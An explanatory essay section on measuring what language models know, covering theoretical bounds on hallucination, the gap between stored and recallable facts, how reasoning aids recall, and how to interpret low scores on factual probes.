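When the model answers prompts, the second term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For a question about someone's birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the Is-It-Valid error rate is 20% and δ is 0.01, then

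err ≥ 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01,

so the model gives a wrong date at least 38% of the time.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to make models err more. The bound holds for any δ but is informative only when δ is small. They argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training can make δ larger, and a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound therefore doesn't make false statements inevitable in a finished assistant.

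They also derive that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts that no pattern can predict, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This gives a theoretical reason to expect low scores on obscure heads, although the result applies to answers the model writes, not to true-or-false verdicts.

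The theorem doesn't justify doubling a factual probe's error rate and calling the result a hallucination rate. A probe records verdicts, usually from a model with further training, and its false tails are seldom chosen uniformly at random. If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", one is valid and the other is an error, so |V| / |E| is 1 and the bound is almost uninformative.

A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with C options and one correct answer:

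err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt.

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could reach by applying a cut-off to its answer probabilities. With two options, the error rate is at least opt. Both theorems set a minimum for errors, not a maximum, so a model that judges statements well can still write false ones, as Gemma's preference for "BMW" shows.

### What GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could recall

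Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the text before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored, or "encoded", if more than half the gradable replies in either task were right. To count as known, the fact also had to pass four questions without the passage, two in each direction.

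GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with reasoning. All 13 models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The two definitions make the gap look larger than a single question would. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If the four results were independent, a model that passed each question for 92% of the facts would know only 72% of them by this measure. The passage may also help the model work out an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing answers that are hard to guess and turning reasoning off for these tasks.

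Obscurity reduced recall much more than it reduced encoding. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could recall 84.6% in the popular group but only 63.3% in the obscure one. Poor short answers about obscure people are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing about them.

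Model size also affected storage and recall differently. In the open Gemma3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors involved facts they had encoded but couldn't recall.

### What reasoning before the answer changes

Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which is surprising because such questions have no steps to work through. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts, since inferring answers from other facts should also have worked for many facts they hadn't stored. The comparison isn't decisive,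 because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

Each model answered every question eight times, to test whether the gains from reasoning were luck. If reasoning only made the guesses more varied, more questions would get at least one right answer, but the model would not be right more consistently. The models trained to reason improved on both measures. Most of the Gemma3 models, which were prompted rather than trained to reason, got at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often, so much of their gain from reasoning could be luck.

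Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning improves accuracy on factual questions, using three models that can run with reasoning on or off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. With this replacement, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of short factual questions, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on a set built from Wikidata triples, up from 45.7%. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so some of the benefit must come from the extra computation.

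The content of the reasoning also matters, since real reasoning worked better than the repeated sentence. It often listed facts related to the question. When the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer and showed the model only a short list of the remaining facts, with reasoning off, the model recovered most of the gain. However, the model may invent some of the facts it lists, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

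How much reasoning helps also depends on how the model uses it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that already reasons, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics problems.

All these experiments asked models to produce answers. The gain may be smaller on true-or-false questions, where the statement already contains the tail. Reasoning could also raise the score without helping the model recall the fact. A model that first writes "Rimbaud was a French poet" has a better chance of rejecting Osaka. I would run a factual probe with reasoning off and on, and use close false tails in both runs. If the gain appears only with distant tails, the model is probably using partial knowledge to rule them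 out.

### What a graph-built test leaves out

A high score applies only to the kinds of facts in the test. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5.1 write its own knowledge graph. They started with the engineer Vannevar Bush, asked for facts about each new entity the model mentioned, and ended with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. Some of these may not exist, but a test built from Wikidata can't cover any of them.

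Open-ended writing covers more than true-or-false questions do, but it is harder to score. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up, then checked individual claims from some of them. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and was not enough to settle 30.5%. Even for entities far from the starting point, where more than 40% of claims could not be settled, at most 2% were contradicted.

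That 68.4% isn't comparable with a true-or-false score, because the model selected what to write about and could leave out anything it had low confidence in. Saeed and Razniewski point out that each article is a single attempt, so omitting a fact isn't evidence that the model lacks it. An unsettled claim may be an obscure fact or something plausible that the model made up.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's freedom by naming the facts it has to include. One prompt asks for an overview of the actor Robin Williams in about 200 words that mentions his occupation, place of birth and children. The scoring program checks these three facts against the graph and marks a missing one wrong. A model that declines to answer gets one point out of three. This tests whether the model can produce several facts at once, but a model can also lose points by following the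 instructions badly. A true-or-false question avoids much of that risk.

### What a low score shows

Missing knowledge is only one explanation for a low score. The model may have misread the instructions, declined to answer, or given the same verdict to nearly every statement. It may also have stored the fact in a form that the question doesn't bring out.

Some scores, such as LLaMA-7B's 1.2% on Luo and colleagues' balanced test, are too low for ignorance to explain. Refusals can also lower a model's score on facts it knows, as may have happened with LLaMA-2-70B.

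A tester can check for a format failure by putting the relevant fact in the prompt. If the prompt states that Rimbaud was born in Charleville and the model still rejects that statement, the problem is in the question or the way the model answers. If the model now answers correctly, the format works, and the model originally got it wrong because it lacked the fact or couldn't access it.

*AgentKGV* provides a realistic version of this check. On rare relations with closely matched false tails, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B had an average F1 of 0.66 across the true and false classes when it worked from its weights alone. One search for documents raised this to 0.78. The model could evidently judge triples better when it had the information, so the format did not cause all of its errors. Repeated searching and training for the task raised the score to 0.87, but that gain reflects both better evidence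 and better judging.

If the model fails without the fact in the prompt and passes with it, the tester still has to find out whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. One way, used by Calderon and colleagues, is to give the model the opening of an encyclopedia article about the head, cut off before the answer, and ask it to continue. For open models, a tester can also train an activation classifier on other facts. Success on either test suggests that the weights contain more than the model's verdicts show. Failure on both makes it more likely that the model never learned the fact, but the passage may be a poor cue, and a better classifier might succeed.
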